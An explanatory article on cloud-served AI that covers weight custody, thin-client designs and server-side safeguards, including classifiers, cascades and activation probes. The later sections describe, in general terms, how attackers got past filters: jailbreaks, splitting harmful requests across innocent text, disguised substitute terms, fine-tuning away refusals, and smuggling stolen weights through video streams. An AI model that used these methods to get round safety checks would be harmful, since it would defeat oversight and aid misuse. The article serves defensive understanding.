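# What to Keep on the Server in Cloud-Served AI: Monitoring, Refusals and Model Weights

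## What runs where when an AI model is served from the cloud?

A cloud-served AI model runs in a data centre, and people reach it over the internet from a browser, a phone app or a terminal. The model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Anyone with a copy of this file can run the model and alter it. The provider is the company that offers the model as a service and decides its safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer their strongest models this way. Users send text and get text back, while the weights stay in the data centre.

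Serving an AI model from the cloud divides the work between machines the provider controls and machines it does not. Which safety measures are effective depends a good deal on how the work is divided, so it helps to follow a single request from one set of machines to the other.

### One request, from keyboard to log

Suppose a shopper asks the chat assistant on a shop's website whether worn boots can be returned. The web page is a client, meaning software outside the provider's control that sends requests to the servers. The shop is a developer, a business that builds its product on a provider's model. Its server forwards the question to the provider through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format for requests between programs. To the provider, the shop's server is also a client.

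The provider's servers first check the account. OpenAI, for instance, accepts either a secret string (an API key) or a short-lived credential, and a revoked key stops working within a few seconds. The shop keeps its key on its own server because malicious users can take a key out of a web page or a mobile app and make requests in the developer's name, as OpenAI warns in its help pages.

The next step is to assemble the prompt, the full text that the model will work from. The shopper's question may be a small part of it, because the shop adds instructions that the shopper never sees, such as its returns policy and the subjects to avoid. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI assembles a prompt, using its coding agent Codex as the example. The client sends labelled pieces, and the server arranges them into a prompt. Each piece has a role, listed here in descending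 priority: system, developer, user, assistant. The server writes the system message and fixes the order of the opening items, while the client supplies the instructions and the list of available tools.

A classifier (a separate model that judges whether a prompt or answer breaks a rule) can check the prompt and intervene before the main model answers. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying that when its classifiers detect a request in certain risky fields, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Claude Fable 5.

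Then the machines that hold the weights run the model on the prompt, a step that engineers call inference. The server first cuts the text into tokens, short chunks that each correspond to a number in the model's vocabulary. It puts all the prompt's tokens through the model in one pass and stores the intermediate results, a phase that *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026) calls prefill. It then produces the answer one token at a time, reusing the stored results to avoid reprocessing earlier tokens. The server handles many requests in the same pass to keep the chips busy, so the shopper's question about boots may share a processor with other users' requests. The serving software sits between the API and the code that drives the chips, where it handles admission, scheduling, memory and output, according to *LLM-Emu* (2026). Only inference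 needs the weights, so the account check, the prompt assembly and the log could all run on machines without a copy.

The server turns the tokens back into text and can stream the answer, sending it in small pieces as the model generates it. Anthropic's *Streaming messages* documents this method for Claude. Another classifier can check the outgoing answer. With streaming, it has to check an incomplete answer, and the shopper may have read the opening lines before the classifier flags a later one.

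Last, the provider keeps a record. By default, OpenAI stores abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. These logs may contain prompts, responses and the classifiers' outputs. Some customers get approval to exclude their content from them.

A follow-up question takes the same path. Codex resends the whole conversation each time, as Bolin explains, and an agent may call the model hundreds of times for one task. In an agent, the model can output a request to run a command. The harness, the software that turns the model into an agent, runs the command and returns the result. In the command-line version of Codex, the harness runs on the user's own computer.

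### Custody, refusal and monitoring

Three safety functions lie along this path. Custody means controlling where copies of the weights exist and who can read them, and it mostly concerns the inference machines. Refusal means declining a harmful request, which can happen at the input check, in the model's trained behaviour or at the output check. Monitoring means watching how people use the model, both live and afterwards, so the provider can find misuse and close accounts.

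A provider can change one of these without changing the others. *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model, except that Fable does not respond to prompts about security, biology, chemistry or distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and gives worse answers about building cutting-edge AI. Anthropic kept the two tiers in its September update, releasing Fable 5.1 to the public and keeping Mythos 5.1 limited to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The same model can serve both groups under different rules because the classifiers run alongside it on the server.

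Securing the weights comes before monitoring and refusals, because a stolen copy runs without the server's checks. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the safeguards the company launched with Claude Opus 4, says the weights need guarding because thieves could set the model up on outside machines and use it persistently, with nobody watching. Their server would have no account check, classifier or log. The provider can revoke an access key in seconds, but it can't recall a stolen file. Measures such as egress limits, which cap how much data may leave the machines that hold the weights, are meant to prevent the theft in the first place.

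Only the refusal behaviour that training has built into the weights survives a theft, and it can be removed quickly. The evidence comes from open-weight models, whose makers publish the weights for download, but a stolen model would be in much the same position. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes filters outside such a model as trivial to disable. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, can remove the built-in refusals. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reports a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that a few dozen training examples can strip out a model's safeguards in minutes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns that attackers may use open weights to look for flaws in similar closed models, which are harder to probe directly because of the provider's controls and monitoring. A stolen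 copy would presumably be even more useful for practising attacks on the original.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that fine-tuning also threatens models whose weights never leave the provider. It cites a 2024 demonstration that worked on the downloadable Llama-2 and on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI offered only through its API. The objection is right about refusals, because a provider that sells fine-tuning lets customers change a model it still holds, and keeping the weights does not by itself keep the trained refusals intact. But that provider can inspect the training examples, keep its classifiers running and close the customer's account. None of these controls would work against someone who had stolen the weights. Anthropic's 2025 standard says that safeguards may be unable to pass its attack tests once a company releases the weights or gives untrusted users "unmoderated" fine-tuning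 access.

### Checks on the client, blind spots on the server

A check in the app cannot bind users, because they can read and alter any program on their own machine. This problem is older than chatbots. MITRE's *CWE-602*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers servers that rely on the client to protect them. In one of its examples, a server has one command that logs a user in and another that changes the user's address. The client sends the address change only after a successful login, but the server does not verify the login, so anyone with an altered client can change an address without logging in. The fix is to repeat on the server every security check that the client performs.

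For a chat product, this means a filter inside the app stops only people who don't modify the app, and instructions inside the app are not really hidden. OpenAI accepts this rule with Codex. It publishes the client's source code, includes the model's instructions in the client, and lets users replace them with their own file. Presumably it can do this because the limits it wants to enforce on users do not depend on those instructions.

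Client-side checks are still useful. MITRE mentions that they give honest users quick feedback, slightly reduce the server's work, and help detect attacks, because if the server receives input that an unaltered client would have rejected, someone may be attacking it. Such checks can also protect users from the model. For example, Codex restricts what the model's shell commands can do on the user's computer, which works because the user wants the restriction.

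A server can check only the data it receives. When Codex runs a command on a laptop, OpenAI receives the text that the harness sends back, and an altered harness could send something other than the command's real output. An altered client could also change much of the earlier conversation, because the client resends it with every request.

A provider sees even less when it looks at each request separately. OpenAI offers some customers zero data retention, under which it does not keep their prompts or the model's responses. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, while the company's existing safety systems for these customers evaluate each interaction separately. OpenAI's remedy is an automated review that links related interactions without showing their content to staff, and its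 developer documentation now lists this as an option. However, if a user splits a task between two providers, each still sees only its own part.

### Who holds what

When a model is served from the cloud, the provider has the original weights and sets the rules. The host owns the hardware the model runs on, and may be a different company. The developer has an API key, its private instructions and its own customers' data. The end user has the client and the answers. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, name three parties that Anthropic's model should act for: Anthropic itself, "operators" (their word for developers) and users. The host is not on that list because it gives the model no instructions, but it may be physically closest to the weights.

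Custody has to keep out the other two parties, insiders and outside attackers. An insider works for the provider or the host and starts with some access, while an outside attacker starts with whatever any customer can get. Anthropic's 2025 standard covered most criminal groups and "basic" insiders, who have no access to the systems that process weights. It left out insiders who have such access or can request it, and state programmes that target the company specifically. So by Anthropic's own account, even a model that never left its servers was only partly protected.

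What each party holds depends on the hosting arrangement, and five arrangements are common. The shopper's request went to the provider's own servers. In a third-party cloud, the provider gives a copy of the model to another company. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs such a service, called Bedrock, and puts each provider's model in accounts operated by the Bedrock team. According to AWS's *Data protection*, providers cannot enter those accounts, so they cannot see the logs, prompts or answers. The host therefore has to do the monitoring. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, with an exemption for some business customers until the end of 2026, and its staff may read what the classifiers flag. AWS's *Data retention* states that the provider, Anthropic, requires human review as a condition of access to these models,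 although it never receives the content.

When a model runs on a customer's premises, the customer is the host. Poolside, which sells AI coding tools, documents deployments that can serve models from local processors. The provider can ship its checks with the model, but the customer can switch them off because they run on the customer's machine, unless the hardware blocks the customer's access, as confidential computing tries to do.

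Models can also run on the user's own device. Chrome and Edge are building in small models that any website can call. *Choose your platform*, web.dev's guide for web developers, says that this keeps the user's data on the machine. It also says that built-in models give no access to their weights, but this applies to the website's developer, while the device's owner has the file on disk. Some makers publish their models' weights, as Google does with Gemma and Meta with Llama, so anyone can download the file and run it anywhere.

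| Arrangement | Host | What an insider or attacker must get past to copy the weights | Refusals that users cannot remove | Who can monitor | What the developer and end user hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own servers | Provider | The provider's security | Input and output checks, plus trained refusals | Provider | Developer: API key, private instructions. End user: client, answers |
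| Third-party cloud | Cloud company | The security of either company | The same, on the cloud company's machines | Cloud company, partly on the provider's terms | The same |
| Customer's premises | Customer | The security of the provider or the customer | Whatever the customer keeps switched on, which binds its staff but not the customer itself | Customer | Customer, as developer: weights, checks, logs. Staff, as end users: client, answers |
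| User's device | End user | Nothing, with a device of their own | None; trained refusals last until someone retrains the model | Nobody, unless the client reports to a server | Developer: the app's code. End user: weights, client, prompts, answers |
| Downloadable weights | Whoever runs a copy | Nothing | None; trained refusals last until someone retrains the model | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever downloads the file: the weights and full control of them |

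## How do thin-client and remote-display designs divide the work?

A thin client takes the user's input and shows the output, while the program runs on a server. Terminals worked the same way in the 1970s, when people typed at a screen and keyboard connected to a mainframe in another room. Stratechery's 2026 essay *Thin Is In* argues that AI has brought thin clients back after decades in which personal computers prevailed. Since a chatbot's computing happens in the data centre, a cheap phone gets about as good an answer as an expensive one.

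The main thin-client and remote-display designs differ in what the server sends the client to display. That choice determines how much software the client needs and how much of the program's data it receives.

### What crosses the wire

The X Window System, which MIT developed in the 1980s, sends drawing commands. A program on a mainframe can send a workstation commands to open a window, draw a line or write text, and the workstation does the drawing. Confusingly, the "server" in X is the software that controls the user's display, and the programs are its "clients" even when they run on a much bigger machine. Scheifler and Gettys (1986), in *The X Window System*, wanted programs to work across a network partly because some software, such as proprietary programs and programs that work on large databases, has to stay on particular machines. They also insisted that the display should never rely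 on a program to send correct data. This is MITRE's rule about clients applied in the other direction, since a faulty remote program could otherwise freeze the user's screen.

The X Window System leaves a lot of work to the user's machine. Richardson, Stafford-Fraser and colleagues (1998) complained in *Virtual Network Computing* that small devices could not run the display software, and that letting a remote machine use your display was inherently dangerous. Programs also started very slowly over long-distance links because they exchanged so many messages with the display before showing anything.

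Their own system, VNC, has one drawing instruction, which puts a rectangle of pixels at a given position. It therefore works with any operating system and any program. The server saves bandwidth by sending only the parts of the screen that have changed, and it has shorter ways to describe some rectangles. When a user scrolls, for example, it can have the viewer copy pixels already on the screen. The server sends an update only when the viewer requests one, so a slow connection gets fewer updates and doesn't fall behind. The viewer keeps nothing that the server can't replace, so a user can disconnect, sit down at another computer and find the cursor where it was.

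X and VNC also differ in what they reveal, since an X display receives text as text and a VNC viewer receives a picture of it. But pictures are large. Baratto, Kim and Nieh (2005) calculate in *THINC* that sending full-screen video as raw pixels, at 1024 by 768 and 30 frames a second, would take over 0.5 Gbit/s. The server therefore has to compress the pictures, which takes processing time.

SLIM, a 1999 design behind Sun Microsystems' Sun Ray terminals, uses a few simple commands to control the display. The terminals have no disk, operating system or applications. Oracle presents this in its Sun Ray documentation as a way to protect intellectual property, because a thief who takes a terminal gets no data.

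THINC, a research system from Columbia University, borrowed the idea and has five display commands. One sends raw pixels, and one copies a region of the screen elsewhere. The other three fill an area with a single colour, a repeated pattern, or two colours arranged by a grid of ones and zeros. The two-colour fill is useful for drawing letters.

The more original part of THINC is that it intercepts drawing requests in the display driver, the layer that normally controls the graphics hardware. When a program asks to paint a rectangle blue, THINC passes the request on as a fill command, whereas VNC waits until the program has painted the rectangle and then has to compress the pixels.

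Many programs draw a window in hidden memory and copy it to the screen when it is finished. Most thin-client systems did not track this hidden drawing, so they could send only the resulting pixels. THINC keeps a list of the commands that drew each hidden region and sends the list when the region is copied to the screen.

In cloud gaming, the game runs on a server with a powerful graphics chip. The player's device sends button presses, and the server returns compressed video and sound. The device needs little more than a video decoder, which nearly all phones have in hardware. Cloud gaming also uses the most bandwidth of these designs. NVIDIA's *System Requirements* for GeForce NOW list minimum speeds of 15 Mbit/s for 720p video at 60 frames a second, 25 Mbit/s for 1080p, and 45 Mbit/s for the highest resolutions at 120 frames a second.

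### How well THINC worked

Baratto and colleagues compared THINC with seven systems then in use: Citrix MetaFrame, Microsoft Remote Desktop, GoToMyPC, X, NX (a compressed version of X), VNC and Sun Ray. In one test, they loaded 54 web pages, using a mechanical device to press the mouse button so that every system got the same clicks. In the other, they played a 35-second video clip full screen. They tested over a fast local network, a simulated link across the United States with a 66-millisecond round trip, and a wireless connection to a small handheld screen.

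THINC loaded web pages up to 1.7 times faster than its rivals on the local network and up to 4.8 times faster on the long link (the paper's conclusion gives 4.5). It also beat an ordinary PC running the browser locally by more than 60%, because the server had a faster processor. X slowed the most over distance, taking about two and a half times as long on the long link. THINC was slower than some rivals on pages that were mostly one large image, because it had no drawing commands to pass on and its compression was basic.

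The thin clients differed more on video, where only THINC played the clip completely and at full speed. NX reached 12% of full quality on the local network, and GoToMyPC less than 2% on the long link. But keeping the video file on the server took about twenty times as much traffic as sending it to the client. THINC sent 117 MB, or about 24 Mbit/s, while a PC that fetched the file and played it locally needed less than 6 MB, or 1.2 Mbit/s.

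The team then ran THINC clients at eleven distant sites, with the server in New York. At every site except Seoul, pages loaded in less than a second and video played perfectly. In Seoul, pages took 1.67 seconds, and a network setting that the team could not change limited the flow of video data.

THINC's inventors ran these tests themselves, against products from 2005, so the exact ratios are weak evidence about today's software. However, the timings made some rivals look faster than they were, because they left out the work done on the client for systems whose code the team could not modify. The comparison with Sun Ray is probably the most useful now, because the two systems have similar commands and THINC was still 22% faster on the local network and 16% faster on the long link. The inventors attribute the difference to how THINC translates a program's drawing into those commands.

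### Kahawai and the cost of sharing the work

A thin client leaves the user's processor almost idle, which seems wasteful when phones have decent graphics chips. *Kahawai* (Cuervo, Wolman and colleagues, 2015) splits the work of drawing a game between the server and the phone or tablet in two ways.

In the first method, the mobile device draws every frame in low detail. The server runs the game twice, in low and high detail, subtracts one picture from the other and sends the difference as video. The device adds the difference to its own picture. In the second method, the device draws a few frames a second in full detail (12 in most of the tests), and the server sends only the frames in between, encoded as changes from earlier frames.

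Both methods save bandwidth. In one scene from the game *Doom 3*, the second method gave excellent quality at 4 Mbit/s, while an ordinary thin client needed around 10 Mbit/s for a slightly worse picture. In a slow-moving scene, it needed just over one-sixth of the thin client's bandwidth. The first method is better suited to very poor connections and gave good quality at 590 kbit/s in one test. But if the high-detail version of a game adds objects such as clouds and grass, the difference may be as large as the full picture.

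In a user study of fifty people, players using Kahawai mostly rated the game about the same as those using a thin client. Kahawai's first method scored somewhat lower for smoothness on the slower link, with a median of 5 out of 7 against the thin client's 6. With only seven or eight players in each group, the study could easily have missed a small difference.

This design requires the device to hold and run its own copy of the game, which must stay in step with the server's copy frame by frame so that the two halves of the picture match. Having a copy on the device does little harm to a company that already sells copies of its games, and it lets people play offline in lower detail. The same split for a language model would put a working model on the user's device, which is a problem for a provider that wants to keep its weights to itself. If that were the model being served, the provider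 would have given up custody of its weights to save bandwidth. It could send a smaller model and keep the larger one, but the user could then copy and alter the smaller one.

### Chatbots, cloud browsers and world models

A chatbot's streamed answer somewhat resembles X. The server sends the words, and the browser or app chooses the font and lays out the lines. The answer arrives as text, so the user can copy and search it.

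"Thin" here means only that the model runs on a server. The client may otherwise be a large program, as Codex's command-line version is. Stratechery gives the example of OpenClaw, agent software that runs on the user's machine but, for most users, calls a model in the cloud. Even a chat web page is not very thin, since it runs in a browser, which is nearly an operating system.

When an agent has to use websites, the provider can run the browser on the server too. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a remote browser session that can, for example, compare products across several sites. ChatGPT should ask for confirmation before an action that is hard to undo or commits the user to something, such as a purchase. If a site requires a step the browser doesn't support, ChatGPT should stop and return the page for the user to review. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* describes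 a fuller version, a virtual computer on which the model can download a file, work on it with typed commands and open the result in a browser. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* confirms that this computer is hosted remotely, separate from the user's own machine.

To the user, the agent's remote browser is like any other remote display, except that a model does most of the clicking. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the agent pauses when a site needs a login and asks the user to take control of the browser, and the system captures no screenshots in the meantime. This limits what the agent sees and what the provider keeps, but the password still has to pass through the remote browser, where the login page is open.

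Cookies, the small files that websites use for purposes such as keeping someone signed in, may also stay on the provider's servers. OpenAI says its cloud browser may save them until the user deletes them. So the remote design that protects the provider's software from the user also moves some of the user's secrets to the provider.

OpenAI's Atlas browser uses the opposite arrangement. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas* describes an agent that works in the user's current browser and can use sites where the user is already signed in. The model still runs on OpenAI's servers, but the browser and its cookies are on the user's computer, which changes what the provider can see of the agent's actions.

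A world model is an AI model that generates a scene frame by frame as the user moves through it. If the provider serves one from the cloud, the user's device sends movements and receives pictures, as in cloud gaming. The model's weights produce the scene, so there is no conventional game with a map and rules that the provider could send to the device. Splitting the work as Kahawai does would again mean putting a model on the device.

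| | Chatbot text | Cloud browser with an agent | Streamed world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays on the server | Weights, classifiers, logs | Weights, classifiers, logs, the browser, saved cookies, working files | Weights, the model's record of the scene so far |
| Client receives | The answer, as text | Pictures of the browser, the agent's messages, finished results | Pictures of the scene |
| Client sends | Prompts, sometimes with the earlier conversation | The task, confirmations, and clicks and typing when the user takes over | The user's movements and other commands |

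### How much wider is a video stream?

Suppose a chatbot writes 50 tokens a second, at about 4 bytes each. That is 200 bytes a second, or 1.6 kbit/s. A modest video stream takes 5 to 10 Mbit/s, roughly 3,000 to 6,000 times as much. At NVIDIA's figure for 1080p, the ratio is over 15,000. An hour of the text is 0.72 MB, and an hour of the modest video stream is 2.25 to 4.5 GB.

The calculation leaves out the labels and addresses that travel with each piece of streamed text. These can be larger than the text itself, but they would have to multiply the traffic by thousands to match a streamed game. A cloud browser falls between the two. If its server sends only changes, as VNC does, a page that nobody is scrolling uses almost no bandwidth, while a page that plays a video uses about as much as a game.

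A remote display therefore improves security by keeping code and files off the user's machine, which is its main attraction. But it also weakens security, because the provider must send out far more data and a thief might hide stolen data in that traffic. A one-terabyte file would take about 158 years to send through a single text stream at 1.6 kbit/s, but only 9 to 19 days through a single video stream.

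Those times assume that the stolen data fills the whole stream, which would leave no picture for the user. A thief who wanted to go unnoticed would have to use a small part of it. Still, much of a picture can change without anyone noticing. When Cuervo and colleagues drew the same scenes on graphics chips from different manufacturers, 33 to 40% of the pixels differed, usually invisibly. Video compression altered over 90% of the pixels in the same test, so it would destroy many such small changes and leave less room for hidden data.

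In a cloud browser, the model can read the page and return short commands, such as where to click, while a separate machine runs the browser and streams the picture. The machines that hold the weights then need to send out only text, so the provider can set a tight egress limit on them. A world model doesn't allow this separation, because its weights generate the pictures. Another machine can compress and forward the frames, but a large flow of data still has to leave the machines that hold the weights.

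### Limits and costs

Users can keep what a remote display shows them by taking a screenshot, recording the stream or photographing the screen. Requiring special viewing software doesn't prevent this, at least with VNC, because someone could write a viewer that saves the pixels. Richardson and colleagues describe a VNC viewer as simple to write, since it needs only a network connection and a way of displaying pixels.

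The design protects the material that never appears on the screen. A user who views a spreadsheet through a remote display can copy the totals but not the formulas behind them, unless the program shows those too. For a chatbot, the design protects the weights but not the answers, which the user has to receive because they are the product. A competitor can use those answers for distillation.

Users notice delay first, because every click has to travel to the server before the screen changes. Web browsing still works fairly well despite this delay. *THINC* reports good results between continents, and *On the performance of wide area thin client computing* found acceptable performance between opposite ends of the United States. Games need shorter delays. Cuervo and colleagues cite studies in which players of fast games tolerated 100 to 200 milliseconds between pressing a button and seeing the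 result, and Kahawai exceeded 100 milliseconds on a link with a 70-millisecond round trip. NVIDIA requires a delay of less than 80 milliseconds to its data centre and recommends less than 40.

A chatbot can tolerate much longer delays than a streamed game, because distance delays only the start of the answer. An agent in a cloud browser may even benefit, because the model and the browser can run close together, and the user's slow connection then affects only the user's view and any steps the user takes over. A streamed world model has the same network delay as a game, plus the time the model needs to generate each frame.

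Cuervo and colleagues describe a related system, Outatime, that hides the delay by predicting what the player might do and sending frames for the possible outcomes in advance. The player sees a faster response, but the server has to send more data.

The server also takes on work that the user's device would otherwise do. GoToMyPC sent less data per web page than any other thin client on the long link, partly because it showed fewer colours, yet it took almost three seconds per page. Baratto and colleagues suspected that its elaborate compression was keeping the server busy. Kahawai's first method puts even more load on the server, which runs two copies of the game for each player. A chatbot's server can handle other requests while a user reads the answer, but a world model's server has to keep generating frames for as long as the user stays in the scene.

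A thin client is useless without a connection. The program on the server may keep running while the client is disconnected, and VNC users can later reconnect to the same session.

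## Which refusals and filters can run on the server?

A provider can run every kind of refusal and filter on its servers, but what each one reads determines how close to the weights it has to run. A filter that reads only text can run on any server the text passes through, while one that reads the model's internal numbers has to run alongside the model.

| Layer | What it works from | Where it can run |
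|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The weights | Inside the model, wherever a copy runs |
| Input classifier | The prompt | Any server that receives the prompt |
| Output classifier | The answer | Any server that receives the answer |
| Exchange classifier | The prompt and the answer together | Any server that receives both |
| Activation probe | The model's internal numbers | The machines that run the model |
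| Routing to a weaker model | A classifier's decision | Any server that can call both models |
| Exemption for vetted users | The customer's account | Any server that checks accounts and controls the classifiers |

### Refusals trained into the weights

Developers train a model to decline harmful requests much as they train it to be polite or to write good code. These refusals need no extra software because they come from the same weights as any other answer.

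Trained refusals are also fairly easy to get round. Anthropic reports that jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safeguards, worked 86% of the time on a Claude model with no classifiers and 4.4% of the time once the company added them. Because the test used jailbreaks, the 86% figure does not measure how often a plainly worded harmful request succeeds. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) also conclude that current training methods do not make refusals robust enough to rely on alone.

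A provider can support the training with written instructions that its server adds to the prompt. In tests, Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports that the safety instructions in the company's chat service improved the results.

### Classifiers that read the text

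In 2025 Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers, which it trains on artificial prompts and answers generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. Anthropic calls this list a constitution, but it is separate from the one that describes Claude's character. Under one rule in the list, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals.

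The 2025 system used one classifier to judge the prompt and another to judge the answer as it streamed, so neither read the whole conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that exploited this. In the first, attackers scattered pieces of a harmful request through innocent material, such as a long computer program, and the input classifier flagged nothing. In the second, the answer used harmless-sounding substitutes for dangerous terms, so it made sense only alongside the prompt.

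Such disguises also make the model perform worse. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49% respectively. This did little to reassure the Anthropic team, because the difference between the two scores suggested that attackers could find disguises that reduced performance less.

They fixed this with the exchange classifier, which reads the prompt first and then checks the answer in batches, together with the prompt, as the model writes it. The server stores its work on the prompt so it doesn't have to reprocess the prompt for every batch. The exchange classifier still took about 50% more compute than the older pair, because a larger model was now reading the answers.

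An exchange classifier needs only text, so it can run on different machines from the model it protects. But it has its own weights, which the provider also has to guard.

### Paying people to break the filters

Anthropic compared the designs by red-teaming them, offering rewards to outsiders who could defeat them. Each participant looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a field. The test had eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the top reward was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the round.

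Language models graded the answers against a checklist based on what an unprotected model had written. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as well as the unprotected model's. A method that produced more than five harmful answers counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

Participants found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older system, and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and participants reported spending an average of 27 hours finding them. Only one method worked on all eight questions against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find.

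The exchange classifier's rate is about half the older system's, but it is based on only two vulnerabilities. At the older rate, we would expect about four in 226,000 queries, and two or fewer would occur by chance about one time in five. The systems also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this made much difference.

### The two-stage cascade

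An exchange classifier uses a lot of compute because it processes all the traffic, nearly all of which is harmless. The next version therefore used two classifiers in a cascade. A small classifier checked every exchange and passed about 10% to a larger, more accurate one, which decided whether to refuse. The small classifier could be over-cautious because a false alarm led only to a second check.

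The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one. Running the small classifier on all traffic and the large one on a tenth of it therefore takes about 43% of the compute needed to run the large one on everything. The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the first exchange classifier. Much of that saving came from other improvements, since the updated large classifier alone used three times less compute than the first.

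In the bounty programme, participants found 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to the cascade, almost exactly the same rate as for the exchange classifier. No participant found a method that worked on all eight questions. But Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that expert attackers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for this version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A bounty programme tests a system against the people who choose to take part, so a good result is weak evidence about better-equipped attackers.

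OpenAI used a similar arrangement for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 in 2025. Its first stage sorted conversations by topic, such as biology, while the first stage of Anthropic's cascade looked for jailbreak attempts.

### Activation probes

As a model processes text, it computes thousands of numbers for each token. Engineers call these numbers activations. A probe is a small formula that uses them to estimate whether an exchange is harmful:

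p = sigmoid(W · activations + b)

W is a list of numbers learned in training, one for each activation. The probe multiplies each activation by its number in W, adds up the results, and adds a constant, b. The sigmoid function turns this total into a probability, p. A total of −3 gives about 0.05, a total of 0 gives 0.5, and a total of 3 gives about 0.95.

The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no work. Cunningham and colleagues consider a probe on Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's downloadable models. The probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

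But the activations exist only on the machines that run the model. The probe in that example reads 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each. At two bytes per number, sending them elsewhere would take about 377 kilobytes per token, over 90,000 times the token's four bytes of text. This would rule out a tight egress limit, so it is much better to run the probe beside the model and send out only the score.

A developer who buys access through an API can therefore add text classifiers but not a probe. If another company hosts the model, the probe has to run on that company's machines. Anthropic said in 2025 that it would keep its real-time classifiers consistent across the third-party clouds that offer its models.

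**Smoothing over 16 tokens.** The probe scores every token, and one flag stops the rest of the answer, so a single token with an unusually high score could block a harmless answer. To prevent this, the team averages the totals over 16 consecutive tokens in training, before applying the sigmoid. If fifteen tokens have a total of −3 each and one has a total of 10, the single token would give a probability above 0.99, but the average is about −2.2, which gives 0.10. Harmful passages usually run for many tokens, so their average stays high. Of the window lengths the team tried, around 16 worked best. In live use, the probe keeps a running average instead, because this requires the server to store only one number.

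**Learning from labels on whole exchanges.** Each training exchange is labelled as harmful or harmless as a whole, with nothing to mark where the harm begins. If two exchanges open with the same innocent paragraph and only one turns dangerous, ordinary training would push the probe's score towards 0.5 throughout that paragraph. The team instead gives more weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. This lets the probe score the opening as harmless without penalty, while confident false alarms are penalized heavily.

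The team tested the probe on about 7,000 jailbreak attempts by people whose work was not in the training data. The probe did better than the small classifier from the cascade and almost as well as the large one. Combining it with the large classifier worked best, apparently because the two make different mistakes. The probe's main drawback was that it flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

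### The production system

In the final version, the probe screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 55% and the classifier's at 45%.

Anthropic ran this system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, starting December 1, 2025. It would have refused 0.05% of queries. In over 1,700 hours of red-teaming the system, participants found one high-risk vulnerability and no method that worked on all eight questions.

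| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Running cost (older system = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is in compute. The production system uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier and almost 30 times less than the older pair.

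Most of the fall in refusals came from something other than exchange classifiers and probes. Anthropic's 2025 system refused 0.38% of real traffic, more than seven times the new figure, but the team's own version of that older design, built for this comparison, refused only 0.073%. The production system refuses slightly more than the two designs before it.

The evidence that the three newer systems are more secure is stronger when their results are combined. Participants found 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in about 993,000 queries to them, less than half the older system's rate. The comparison is still rough because Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards partway through.

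Cunningham and colleagues also found that ordinary software bugs can act as jailbreaks. A classifier does nothing if a configuration error stops it from receiving the text, so they recommend testing the whole path from request to answer.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind uses probes in Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues developed them on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their probes read one middle layer of the model and classify only the user's input, whereas Anthropic's read every layer and also monitor the answer.

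Long inputs caused the most trouble. If a probe averages its scores over a long document, a short harmful passage hardly changes the result. Training on long documents would have helped, but it cost over ten times as much, so the team instead designed probes that score a text by its highest-scoring part.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's reason for smoothing, which is that one high score may mean nothing. Google's preferred probe deals with both problems by averaging the scores within windows of ten tokens and then taking the highest average.

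Google's cascade lets a request through if its probe score is low, flags it immediately if the score is high, and sends only the uncertain cases to a language model. Anthropic's production system, by contrast, runs a second check before every refusal. With Gemini 2.5 Flash judging about 8% of requests, Google's cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. It cost roughly one-fiftieth as much as using Flash on every request.

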